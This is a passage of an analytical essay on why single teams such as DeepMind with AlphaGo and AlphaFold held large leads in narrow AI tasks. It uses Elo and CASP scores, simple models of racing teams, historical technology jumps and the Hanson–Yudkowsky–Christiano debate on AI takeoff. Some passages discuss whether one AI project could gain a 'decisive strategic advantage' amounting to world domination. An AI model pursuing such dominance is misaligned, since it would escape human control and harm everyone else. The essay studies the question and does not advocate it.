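# Why single teams have held large leads in narrow areas of AI, and what that implies for competition in general-purpose AI

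## What counts as a narrow AI lead, and what might explain one?

AlphaGo is a computer program for the board game Go, built by DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one. Mohammed AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that only a handful of researchers were working on Go, and he saw no direct use for the result outside the game.

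AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. AlQuraishi, a computational biologist in the field, counted dozens of academic groups and perhaps a few hundred researchers working on this problem, with decades of work behind them. DeepMind still finished well ahead of them in 2018, the first time it competed.

In both cases DeepMind held a narrow lead, meaning one team's large advantage on one well-defined task. Such a lead depends heavily on how the task is defined. In 2018, AlphaFold placed first on proteins with novel folds, but an academic team, the Zhang group, placed first on proteins whose folds resemble known ones, according to AlQuraishi's journal letter *AlphaFold at CASP13* (2019). Saying that DeepMind was far ahead "in protein structure" that year therefore combines a task it won with one it lost.

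### Time lead and margin

There are two ways to measure a lead. The time lead is how long it takes a second team to match the first team's result. The margin is the difference in score between the best and second-best systems at a given time.

A team can lead by a wide margin in performance but only a short time, or the reverse. Suppose a laboratory builds a program for reading damaged manuscripts that scores 90 out of 100, while the next-best program scores 60. The laboratory publishes its method, and five months later a rival also scores 90. The margin was 30 points, but the time lead was only five months. Now suppose a company's flood-forecasting program scores 81, its competitor's scores 80, and the competitor takes four years to catch up. The margin is one point, but the time lead is four years.

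The time lead depends on both the margin and how fast the followers improve. If the margin is *m* points and the followers gain *r* points a year, the time lead is roughly *m* / *r* years. The manuscript readers were gaining 72 points a year and the flood forecasters a quarter of a point. A wide margin is therefore not enough to tell whether a lead will last without knowing the followers' pace.

A time lead is measured against a fixed result. If a rival in 2018 matches the leader's 2016 score, a time lead of two years has ended, even if the leader has since improved and the margin is as wide as before. A time lead also keeps growing when nobody tries to match the result, so a record that has stood for ten years in a field everyone has left is poor evidence that it was hard to beat.

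### How Go programs and protein models get their scores

Researchers usually rate Go programs on the Elo scale, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers gives the expected result of a game between them. If player A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and player B has *R*<sub>B</sub>, then A's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

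*E*<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>).

Two players with equal ratings can each expect to score 0.5 a game. A player 200 points ahead can expect about 0.76, a player 400 ahead about 0.91, and a player 800 ahead about 0.99. After each game the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and both change more when the result was unexpected. The scale has no upper limit, and only the differences between ratings are meaningful, and only for players linked by games against each other or against shared opponents.

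The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a blind contest in predicting protein structures. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others founded it in 1994 and have held it every two years since, according to the review *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*. In the current round, from May to August, the organisers look for proteins whose structures experimenters are about to determine and release the sequences to contestants (CASP organisers, 2026). Contestants submit their predictions before the experimental structures are public, and independent assessors then compare the two without knowing who made each prediction. Because contestants cannot tune their models to unpublished structures, a win at CASP convinces people who would distrust a laboratory's own figures.

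The most common CASP score is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and find what percentage of the amino acids lies within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom). The score is the average:

GDT = (P<sub>1</sub> + P<sub>2</sub> + P<sub>4</sub> + P<sub>8</sub>) / 4.

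A predicted protein structure scores 70 on GDT if 40% of its amino acids are within 1 ångström of their experimentally determined positions, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8. Unlike Elo, GDT stops at 100, so margins have to shrink as the field approaches that limit. In 2020, on moderately difficult proteins, AlphaFold scored around 90 and the best of the other teams typically scored 75, Moult told *Scientific American* ("DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures"). No later entrant could beat a score of 90 by 15 points. The limit also means that a 15-point GDT margin can't be meaningfully compared with a 400-point Elo margin.

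CASP is also a poor measure of time leads because it runs every two years. A rival that matches the winner eight months after one round has no official result to prove it until the next.

CASP, the protein structure prediction assessment, is especially useful for judging competition because it records who enters. Participation grew from 35 groups in the first round to 253 in the seventh, according to the organisers' report on that round, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*. In 2018, when AlphaFold first entered, 98 research groups from 21 countries tested 185 methods, according to that round's summary paper, which one university's course pages list as *Risultati CASP13*. For the 2026 round, the organisers list 269 registered groups, 74 of them automatic prediction servers. These counts follow different rules, so they can't be read as a consistent series, but they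 do show that AlphaFold had many rivals.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation for a lead in a narrow area is that few other teams were seriously competing, often because there was little money in success. In a neglected field, the best existing system performs well below what current methods could achieve, so the first team to apply those methods with normal resources can make several years' worth of progress at once. That team may be brilliant, but a competent one would also have jumped ahead.

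Selection, by contrast, affects which leads come to people's attention. Laboratories enter areas where they expect to win, and observers notice and cite large leads but forget small ones. Each lead is still real, but anyone judging from a few famous ones would overestimate how large a lead to expect normally.

The third possible explanation is a capability advantage, meaning that the winning team had much better ideas, people, engineering or computing power than anyone else and would have finished far ahead even against a full field of serious rivals. Of the three, this explanation would most worry someone who fears that one company could pull far ahead in general-purpose AI.

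They lead to different expectations about things one can check.

| Source of the lead | Number of rivals | Speed of catch-up | The next contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low competition | Few, or many who each put in little | Quick once others have a reason to try; none at all if they never get one | Small leads wherever money has drawn in strong teams |
| Selection | Any number, so long as the lab saw an opening | No particular speed; famous leads last longer than typical ones | Smaller leads in contests that the lab did not pick, and in a full list that includes the forgotten ones |
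| Capability advantage | Large leads even against many strong rivals | Slow, even for rivals with money and motive | The same team far ahead again, including on ground that others chose |

The column on rivals is hard to interpret because the number of groups doesn't measure effective effort, meaning the talent, computing power, engineering and coordination that go into a problem. A hundred small laboratories that keep their findings from one another may amount to less competition than two large companies. AlQuraishi counted dozens of groups working on protein folding, yet still asked how such an important problem could be "so badly neglected". If he is right, protein folding had many rivals but little competition, and the case against the low-competition explanation is weaker than it appears from the entry lists.

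How quickly rivals catch up is ambiguous evidence too. A rival that reproduces a result within months of reading the winner's paper has shown that the result was easy to copy, but might not have found the method alone. A team with a real advantage in discovery might keep producing new results that everyone else then copies. Slow catch-up may mean only that nobody cared about the result. The informative cases are those in which rivals had a strong reason to catch up and did not have the winner's method.

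All three explanations can apply to the same lead. A strong laboratory looks for promising problems, chooses one with weak competition, and wins by a wide margin, and the public remembers that win but not the project the laboratory quietly dropped. One way to separate the explanations is to estimate how much of the lead would have remained if ten well-funded teams had also entered, or if somebody else had chosen the problem. A lead that would survive both changes is good evidence of superior capability. If either change would have erased it, the lead is little evidence of how the team would do against determined competitors.

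### Where the dispute comes from

People argue about a board game in this way because of an older disagreement over whether one AI project could outpace the rest of the world. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, an event known as "foom". A book under both their names collects the exchange.

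In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a single project could gain what he called a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a set of notes for a reading group on the book, defines this as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The answer depends on the gap between the leading project and the next. Bostrom noted that in some historical technology races the gap ran from a few months to a few years, and he argued that a faster takeoff, meaning a quicker rise from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, would widen the gap in capability.

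The same time lead gives a larger margin in capability when progress is faster. If a rival is six months behind and capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 40% ahead. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times ahead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner as saying that a lead of mere months could be decisive during a rapid intelligence explosion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), however, argues that very advanced AI might overwhelm competitors who have today's systems yet give no decisive advantage over competitors who are only slightly behind.

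In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a new version of its Go program that learned by self-play, without any human games. The program starts out knowing only the rules and plays against itself, at first almost at random. For each move it searches through possible continuations and usually finds a better move than its neural network would have picked alone. When the game ends, training adjusts the network so that its first guesses come closer to the search's results and it predicts the winner more accurately. The improved network then plays the next batch of games, always against an opponent of its own strength. Self-play suits games because the rules are exact and the result is clear. It also lets a newcomer with enough computing power start without the knowledge that specialists in the game have built up.

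In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of a debate with Hanson. The program ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play, and discarded centuries of human Go theory. As Yudkowsky recalled the debate, Hanson had expected that fitting AI to any particular domain would take many components from many companies, so no single laboratory could pull far ahead. DeepMind seemed to have pulled far ahead with a simple design. To the extent that nobody else could quickly build the same thing, Yudkowsky credited Google's chips, DeepMind's concentration of expertise, or both. These explanations concern capability, and the post does not consider that other organisations may have had little reason to try. Yudkowsky did grant that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is clearly not a general AI.

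Yudkowsky expects powerful AI to arrive abruptly. He thinks a team that finds the right design may go from unremarkable results to a commanding lead in a very short time, before rivals have even a slightly worse version. On this view, if a laboratory can already open such a gap in Go without the self-improvement he expects from general AI, large leads should be less surprising later.

Hanson expects capability to come from a great many tools, most of them specialised, which many organisations improve in small steps. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he was willing to call AlphaGo a "lump", a bigger jump than one would see if every team advanced equally at all times. But he thought it was no bigger than other lumps in the past 70 years of computing. He said his view could change if he saw cases in which one large innovation made a big difference to a system's performance.

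Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took over the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson, explained AlphaGo by a lack of competition. In the blogger Scott Alexander's paraphrase, in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, too few people were interested in AI before AlphaGo to fill in the intermediate steps that would have made progress look smooth. Christiano therefore expected far fewer cases like AlphaGo once trillions of dollars were going into the field. Yudkowsky was mildly sceptical that the money would come, because he thought regulation would hold back profitable products, but neither man treated that as central to their disagreement.

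## How large a lead should we expect when few teams compete?

Christiano's account of AlphaGo applies his broader view of how technologies grow, which he set out in an online chat with Yudkowsky in September 2021. He distinguished innovation from industry. During innovation, a few people tinker with something hardly anyone else cares about, and a clever prototype can put its makers years ahead. Once the technology starts to matter, it attracts much more money and staff, competing firms use up the obvious improvements, and progress becomes a steady run of small gains. The technology is then an industry, and outsiders can predict its progress fairly well from a graph. Christiano considered computers, aircraft, solar panels and genome sequencing ordinary examples.

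On this view, early jumps are large because few people work on a technology before it is useful, which is also why those jumps rarely change much. Few people were working on powered flight, partly because the first aeroplanes had little use, so the Wright brothers could leap ahead. By the time aeroplanes mattered, an industry was improving them. Christiano therefore expected big jumps to become rarer as a technology gained importance. The atomic bomb was the hardest case for his view, at the outer limit of what he found plausible. He noted that the United States, which built it, accounted for roughly 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

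Yudkowsky cited the Wright Flyer as support for his own view. He expects the AI that matters to be a similar invention, one that succeeds without first spending years as an industry.

Christiano described a tendency. Two simple models give a rough idea of how many rivals it takes to shorten a lead and when adding more makes no difference.

### How long the winner stays ahead

Suppose several teams are pursuing the same result, and each succeeds at random at a constant rate of *r* per year. The chance that a given team has not succeeded after *t* years is e<sup>−*rt*</sup>, and its average wait is 1/*r* years, or ten years if *r* = 0.1.

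Now let *n* equal teams race. When one of them succeeds, the other *n* − 1 are still working. Because their rates are constant, their past failures have no bearing on how soon they will succeed. The chance that none of them has matched the winner *t* years later is e<sup>−(*n*−1)*rt*</sup>, so the average time lead is

1 / ((*n* − 1)*r*).

At *r* = 0.1 this gives:

| Teams | Average wait for the first success | Average lead | Chance that the lead exceeds five years |
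|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 10 years | 61% |
| 6 | 1 year 8 months | 2 years | 8% |
| 21 | just under 6 months | 6 months | about 1 in 22,000 |

Individual leads vary widely around these averages. Half are shorter than 69% of the average, and one in ten is more than 2.3 times the average. Even so, a five-year lead would be unremarkable over one equally able rival but very surprising over twenty.

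Real teams are not equal, so suppose the leader succeeds at rate *a* per year and all its rivals together at rate *b*. The leader succeeds first with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). If it does, the average wait until a rival succeeds is 1/*b* years, so the leader's expected lead doesn't depend on its own rate. A leader with a rate of 0.5, facing rivals who total 0.1, wins 83% of the time and then leads by ten years on average. Against rivals who total 2, the same leader wins 20% of the time and then leads by six months on average. In the first of these races, a rival wins the other 17% of the time and then leads the much stronger team by two years on average.

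In this model, the length of a lead reflects how weak the other teams were, so the winner's strength has to be judged by how often it wins. A laboratory that won one contest by ten years might be no better than average, but one that kept winning against strong competitors would have to be very good, even if its leads lasted only a few months.

Money comes in through the number of teams. Suppose that each team pays an entry cost *F*, then a running cost *c* per year until somebody wins, and that the winner collects a prize *V*. With *n* equal teams, each wins with probability 1/*n*, and the race lasts 1/(*nr*) years on average. More teams have reason to enter until the expected profit reaches zero:

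*V*/*n* − *c*/(*nr*) − *F* = 0, which gives *n* = (*V* − *c*/*r*)/*F*.

Suppose entry costs $10 million, running costs are $2 million a year and *r* is 0.1. A prize of $40 million then supports two teams, $80 million supports six, and $230 million supports 21. Raising the prize from $40 million to $230 million, a less than sixfold increase, cuts the average lead from ten years to six months. These figures are invented, but they show how Christiano could be right about Go even if its few programmers were as talented as anyone.

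The constant rate is a strong assumption. It suits a search for one unpredictable insight, where a team that has worked for eight years is no closer than one that started yesterday, but it doesn't suit most engineering. Suppose the result takes 25 steps, and a team still needs ten years on average to finish. Two equal teams would then finish about 2.2 years apart on average, compared with ten years if the result depended on one insight, because good and bad luck on the 25 steps mostly cancels out. The leader's speed also matters now. On average, a team that works twice as fast as its only rival finishes about five years ahead, and one that works ten times as fast finishes about nine years ahead. The expected lead therefore depends on whether the problem requires one big idea or many small ones, as well as on how many teams are trying.

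The model also assumes that teams succeed independently. If every team needs the same outside advance, such as faster chips or a new general method, they may all become able to solve the problem at about the same time, so the lead could be only months even with two teams.

The model fails when one team's win changes its rivals' rates. Once the winner publishes, rivals can copy its method. A rival whose rate was 0.1 a year might then have a rate of 2, which cuts the expected lead from ten years to six months even with no new teams. If rivals lose interest instead, their rate drops to zero and the lead never ends. The formula therefore describes a lead over teams that keep trying without the winner's method, and leads in the historical record are rarely of that kind.

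### How far ahead the best team gets

Adding rivals always shortens the expected time lead in the model above, but it does not always narrow the expected margin in score. Suppose that *n* teams each make one attempt at a task, and that their scores are independent draws from the same distribution, so no team is better than any other beforehand. The expected margin is then the average gap between the highest and second-highest scores, and it depends on how quickly very high scores become rarer as they increase.

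| Teams | Normal distribution | Exponential distribution | Pareto distribution, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 1 | 8.9 |

The units are standard deviations for the normal distribution, the average score for the exponential, and the lowest possible score for the Pareto. The columns can't be compared with one another, so what matters is how each changes from top to bottom.

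In a normal distribution (a bell curve), each extra point above the average cuts the chance of scoring higher by a larger factor than the last. With a hundred teams, the best one has several others close behind it. In an exponential distribution, each extra point cuts that chance by the same factor, so the best team's average lead over the second-best is the same however many teams compete.

The Pareto distribution has a much fatter upper tail. With an exponent of 2, doubling a score cuts the share of teams above it to a quarter. If the second-best score is *s*, the chance that the best exceeds some larger score *x* is (*s*/*x*)<sup>2</sup>, and the best score averages 2*s* however many teams enter. More entrants raise the second-best score on average, so they also raise the average margin between the top two.

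Adding teams shrinks the winner's expected lead when the distribution of team results has an upper tail thinner than an exponential's, and widens it when the tail is fatter. A fat tail is one way to represent lumpy progress, in which a few large advances account for most of the gain. If a hundred equally capable teams competed in a very lumpy field, the winner would look far more capable than the rest, but it would have only a 1% chance of winning the next contest, the same as every other team.

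Whether the lead grows with the number of teams also depends on the scale. The logarithm of a Pareto score follows an exponential distribution, so a lead that grows with the number of teams in raw units stays constant on a logarithmic scale. Elo is roughly logarithmic, since each 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

### How lumpy is innovation?

Hanson has argued for years that single innovations are rarely big enough to put one AI project far ahead. In a reply to Yudkowsky's claims about AlphaGo Zero, Hanson cited a large body of research on innovation, which finds that most of the value usually comes from many small innovations. He thought computer science and AI had followed the same pattern so far. He accepted nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as possible exceptions to the general pattern.

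AlphaGo Zero did not change Hanson's mind, because one extreme event is weak evidence about a whole distribution. He wrote that one very large terrorist attack or earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how attacks or earthquakes are distributed, though two big AI advances in a row would be stronger evidence. The comparison holds only partly, because attacks and earthquakes are well known for having fat tails, so experts already expect an occasional very large one. Someone who believed that AI progress followed a bell curve should change their view after a single advance far outside it. For Hanson's view to remain unchanged after AlphaGo Zero, it must already have allowed for occasional very large advances, and his real claim is that they are rare and account for little of the total value.

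Hanson also proposed a test based on citations. Papers that report bigger advances tend to be cited more, so a field with unusually lumpy progress should have unusually lumpy citations. A paper in *Science* had reported that citation counts follow nearly the same curve in most disciplines once researchers divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year. The curve is roughly log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve. Hanson predicted that citations of recent machine learning papers would not be much lumpier than those in most other fields, and he would count much lumpier citations as evidence against his view.

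A log-normal distribution falls between the columns of the table above. If the logarithm of a score has a standard deviation of 1, the best of two teams typically scores about 3.1 times as much as the other. With ten teams, the ratio between the best and the next best falls to 1.7, and with a hundred it falls to 1.4. More competition therefore narrows the lead as a ratio but widens it in points, because the top scores themselves rise.

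Under the same curve, the top 1% of papers would collect about 9% of all citations, so small innovations can account for most of the value even though the big ones stand out. A team that happened to have one of those top papers could be well ahead for a while, even in a field where most long-run progress came from elsewhere.

Citations measure lumps only indirectly. Hanson later noted that his test could fail if papers attract citations according to their rank within a field rather than the absolute size of their contribution. The best paper of the year in a slow field would then be cited about as heavily, relative to the average, as the best paper in a field that had just made a leap, and every field would show the same curve however lumpy it was. He thought this unlikely and wanted to see clear evidence before believing it. But ranking would also produce the nearly uniform citation curves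 he relies on, so they can't settle the matter by themselves. He suggested that data on the value of patents might be more direct, since a patent's value doesn't have to depend on its rank.

### Jumps in thirty-eight technology trends

Another way to find out how often progress is lumpy is to look at long records of it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, collected historical data on 38 trends, including ship size, bridge spans, explosives, superconductors and chess programs. To measure a jump, the researchers worked out how fast a trend had been improving and asked how many years of that progress a new record represented:

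jump in years = (new record − old record) / previous yearly rate − years since the old record.

If a record stood at 600 units, had been rising by 2 a year, and reached 800 five years later, the 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years.

Twenty of the 38 trends contained at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 contained one of at least a hundred years. Many of these jumps came from sparse old data in which the earlier trend was unclear. Ten events produced jumps of at least a hundred years that the researchers judged robust, meaning that the new record clearly broke from a well-established trend. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these proportions are at best a loose upper limit for technology in general.

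The most useful result for Christiano's argument is which kinds of trends had jumps. The researchers sorted trends by what each one measured. A feature is a desirable quality that falls well short of a technology's whole purpose, such as the size of a ship. A performance measure comes close to what people want from the technology, such as the amount of cotton one worker can gin in a day.

| What the trend measures | Trends | With a jump over 10 years | With a jump of 100 years or more |
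|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Performance of a product | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Everything else | 8 | 1 | 1 |

None of the six trends in product performance had a jump of a hundred years. If jumps were unrelated to the kind of measure, six trends picked at random from the 38 would all lack one only about 4% of the time. But the trends overlap, with several tracking the heights of buildings and other structures in slightly different ways, so the evidence is weaker than that percentage suggests.

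We would expect this pattern if big jumps happen mainly on measures that few people were trying to improve. But the kind of measure is only a stand-in for the amount of competition. The project's researchers recorded guesses about effort for some of the jumps and none for the trends that stayed smooth, so their data can't show directly whether more effort makes jumps rarer.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how each of the ten robust events came about. One was the steamship SS Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump of roughly 400 years of progress if ship size had been growing exponentially. Grace could find little reason for it beyond the enthusiasm of its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel. Its owners never filled its cargo holds, and it was apparently forty years before anyone built a ship that was larger on many measures.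 Brunel kept a large lead for decades because nobody else wanted a ship like his.

The early transatlantic telegraph cables also depended heavily on one backer, Cyrus West Field, who raised the money and led all five attempts. A cable laid in 1858 failed after about a month, and the next working cable took another eight years, mostly for lack of support. In the terms of the first model, the combined rate of everyone else was close to zero.

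Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The project that built them cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, which Grace thought was presumably a sharp rise over earlier spending on explosives research, and it came soon after physicists discovered nuclear fission. So a field with very large total spending can still jump if a new physical effect appears and one project suddenly outspends everyone else on it.

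A large jump in a trend doesn't imply that one team has a large lead. After the First World War, several teams prepared to compete for the *Daily Mail*'s large cash prize for the first non-stop Atlantic flight. John Alcock and Arthur Brown won it in 1919, crossing at about four times the speed of the fastest liners, a gain equal to some 350 years of progress at the old rate. The jump was so large because aircraft had been getting faster for years before any had the range to cross an ocean. Any other winner would have produced nearly the same jump, so its size doesn't show how far Alcock and Brown were ahead of their rivals.

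High-temperature superconductors are similar. In 1987 researchers found a material that carries electricity without resistance at over 90 kelvin, a jump in the record temperature equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. By 1988, other materials in the same family had raised the record to around 125 kelvin. The advance was very large, but the record didn't last long in a field that had suddenly become crowded.

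The study is also hard to apply to modern AI. It includes only two AI trends: the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and the error rate in an image-recognition contest that AlexNet, an early deep neural network, won in 2012. Neither had a jump of more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, which is the study's threshold for counting a jump. Ten years of progress is an enormous amount in a fast-improving field, so a team could be three years ahead of all its rivals, which would matter a great deal commercially, without showing up in the data. Christiano's best guess is that DeepMind's strongest Go program was about ten years ahead of trend, right at the threshold.

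### Deciding what counts as the field

A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised a difficulty for Christiano's view. Whether a field has few or many competitors depends on how broadly we define it. Very few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers began, but quite a few were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. After any surprise, a defender of Christiano's view can say that the winner was alone in some narrower field, which would let the view explain every outcome and therefore predict nothing. For example, if a small group built a transformative AI with a new method, the defender could say that many people had been working on AI but few on that method.

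Part of the answer is to define the field before the contest begins, and to define it by the result rather than the method. If the result is the best score on a given test, then everyone trying to raise that score is a rival, whatever technique they use. The first model already works this way, since the rate *b* adds up every route by which a competitor might succeed. Christiano replied that a new method usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small field, nobody pays attention until the new method overtakes the old. In a field with a lot of money at stake, people notice and invest well before then, so outsiders can track both methods and see that the new one is about to overtake. He also asked the commenter for examples of unknown methods suddenly overtaking the best way of doing something that many people cared about. He thought such cases happen but account for a small share of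 progress.

The commenter also questioned the direction of cause and effect. People may flock to fields that offer many small, profitable improvements because ordinary researchers can make headway there. A field with only a few huge discoveries left would attract few people, since most would get nowhere. Lumpy progress would then cause the small numbers rather than result from them, and even a lot more funding wouldn't make progress smoother. Neither the models nor the technology trends rule this out. Testing it would require finding fields where money arrived for outside reasons, such as a war or a prize, and checking whether progress became smoother afterwards.

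If a product's quality is the average of many separate abilities, good luck in some will offset bad luck in others. Broad products should therefore have smaller margins than narrow ones, even with the same number of teams. Among ten equal teams whose scores follow a bell curve, the best leads the second by an average of 0.54 standard deviations on any one ability. On the average of a hundred independent abilities, the expected gap is a tenth of that. The commenter replied that impact itself may be fat-tailed, so one ability could outweigh all the rest, as the atomic bomb did among weapons. Averaging would then do little to shrink the lead.

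### Investors who arrive late

Yudkowsky attacked a different part of the argument, the assumption that money will arrive in time. During the chat, share prices were falling over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, which he had been reading about for several weeks. He thought markets had also reacted late to Covid and the American mortgage crisis. Financial markets have far more participants than the AI industry and are much easier to enter, so if even they react late, he saw little reason to trust investors to spot a valuable kind of AI years ahead and fill in all the intermediate steps. Elsewhere he wrote that the decisive advance might come from a line of work that few people had pushed since a prototype two years earlier.

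Christiano replied that the market had fallen 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky agreed that a move of about 2% was mostly noise and said he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande. The exchange ended with little agreement about what they could learn about AI from stock prices.

The example is weaker than it looks, because a late market usually surprises everybody at once. To gain a lead, one team must see the opportunity first and bet heavily on it while the others do nothing. Yudkowsky's two-year gap describes that situation. In the first model, the leader had a rate of 0.5 and its rivals had a combined rate of 2. If the rivals start two years late, the leader wins about 71% of the time instead of 20%, and its average lead grows from six months to about a year and a half.

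## Did DeepMind lead at Go because few others were trying?

Programmers had worked on Go for nearly half a century before AlphaGo, mostly alone or in small groups. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968 as part of a thesis on pattern recognition. By 1987 programs played better than human beginners, and they took about 30 more years to pass the best professionals (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*).

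Two of the strongest programs before AlphaGo each had a single main developer. The French computer scientist Rémi Coulom began Crazy Stone in 2005, and the Japanese programmer Yoji Ojima wrote Zen. Both relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many quick, partly random games to the end from a given position and more often tries the moves that have done best so far. Crazy Stone reached 5 dan in January 2012 and 6 dan in March 2014 on KGS, an online server that ranks both people and programs. Strong amateurs there hold dan ranks, which rise from 1 dan.

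Facebook began work on its program, darkforest, in May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). Its developers trained a neural network to predict a player's next moves and then added tree search. Tian and Zhu (2015) reported in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* that the version with search held a stable 5 dan on KGS, about level with Zen and Crazy Stone.

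In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay published the day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Miles Brundage estimated that Facebook had one or two people working on Go and DeepMind had 15 to 20. He knew of no earlier Go program with a team nearly as large as DeepMind's. About a year earlier, game AI experts at a meeting had generally agreed that a concerted push by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go.

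### AlphaGo's margin over other programs

AlphaGo added two neural networks to tree search. The policy network suggests promising moves, so the search can ignore most other moves. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained the policy network on about 29 million positions from strong amateurs' games on KGS, and improved a copy of it by self-play. It then trained the value network on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

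In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, though Fan won two of five faster, informal games. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) also reports a tournament against other programs, in which AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games while running on a single machine. The table shows ratings from that tournament and from a separate test of AlphaGo on different hardware. CPUs are ordinary processors, and GPUs are chips that run neural networks much faster. The last column applies the Elo formula to each rating.

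| Program | Hardware | Elo | Expected score against Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachi (open source) | 16 CPUs | 1,298 | 3% |
| Zen | 8 CPUs | 1,888 | 44% |
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1,929 | – |
| AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2,181 | 81% |
| AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 2 GPUs | 2,738 | 99% |
| AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 | 99.6% |
| AlphaGo | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 | 99.9% |
| AlphaGo | 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs | 3,168 | 99.9% |

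The hardware test allowed two seconds a move and the tournament five, so comparisons between them are rough.

### Hardware, data and staff

Brundage argued that comparing the largest version of AlphaGo with Crazy Stone means comparing what more than a dozen leading researchers can do with a large cluster to what a small team can do with modest hardware. He found no rival program that used more than about 36 CPUs. On one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone, and perhaps no stronger than Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen that briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly with the help of neural networks. He concluded that AlphaGo's algorithms probably did bring some gain on equal hardware, but a much smaller one than the headline ratings suggested.

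The one-GPU version is unusual, however. Adding a second GPU raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 points, while adding 278 more, along with 1,872 CPUs, raised it by only another 430. With one GPU, the two networks had to share a chip, which probably limited the search. On two GPUs, AlphaGo was about 800 points ahead of Crazy Stone. Zen19X, at one dan above the Zen in the table, might have rated about 2,100, still about 600 points behind two-GPU AlphaGo. Facebook could easily have matched that hardware. Brundage reported that the largest version of Facebook's program used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as single-machine AlphaGo, and it was still a 5 dan program.

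Training AlphaGo's networks took more computing power, but not a prohibitive amount. The three main runs each used 50 GPUs, for about three weeks, one day and one week. Together they would take a single GPU roughly four years. That excludes the self-play games and failed experiments, which the team doesn't itemise.

Brundage thought that DeepMind's large collection of KGS games might have contributed to the result, but he had not checked what data other teams used. His point about staff is stronger. A team of 15 to 20 can pursue several ideas at once and engineer each of them well, and AlphaGo's ratings show gains from both. Silver and colleagues tested a version of AlphaGo with the policy network and tree search but no value network, a design broadly similar to that of Facebook's program. It rated 2,416, nearly 500 points above Crazy Stone. Restoring the value network added about another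 500 points. So perhaps half of the lead came from doing better what others were already attempting, and half from a component that the team was the first to make work in Go.

Staff numbers don't show whether DeepMind led because it faced little competition or because its team was more capable. The team was large by the standards of the field, but it also included David Silver and Aja Huang, who knew computer Go well. Facebook could have afforded a team as big but assigned only one or two people, so a count of companies working on Go would overstate the competition.

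Experts disagreed over how surprising AlphaGo's victory was. Coulom had said in *Wired* that such a victory was another ten years away. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go was at most five years off. Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, so AlphaGo came about a year later than he expected.

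### How many years ahead?

Christiano worked out his estimate in the September 2021 chat with Yudkowsky, counting first in stones, the unit of Go handicaps. The weaker player may place extra stones before the game starts, and each one makes up for a difference of roughly one amateur dan.

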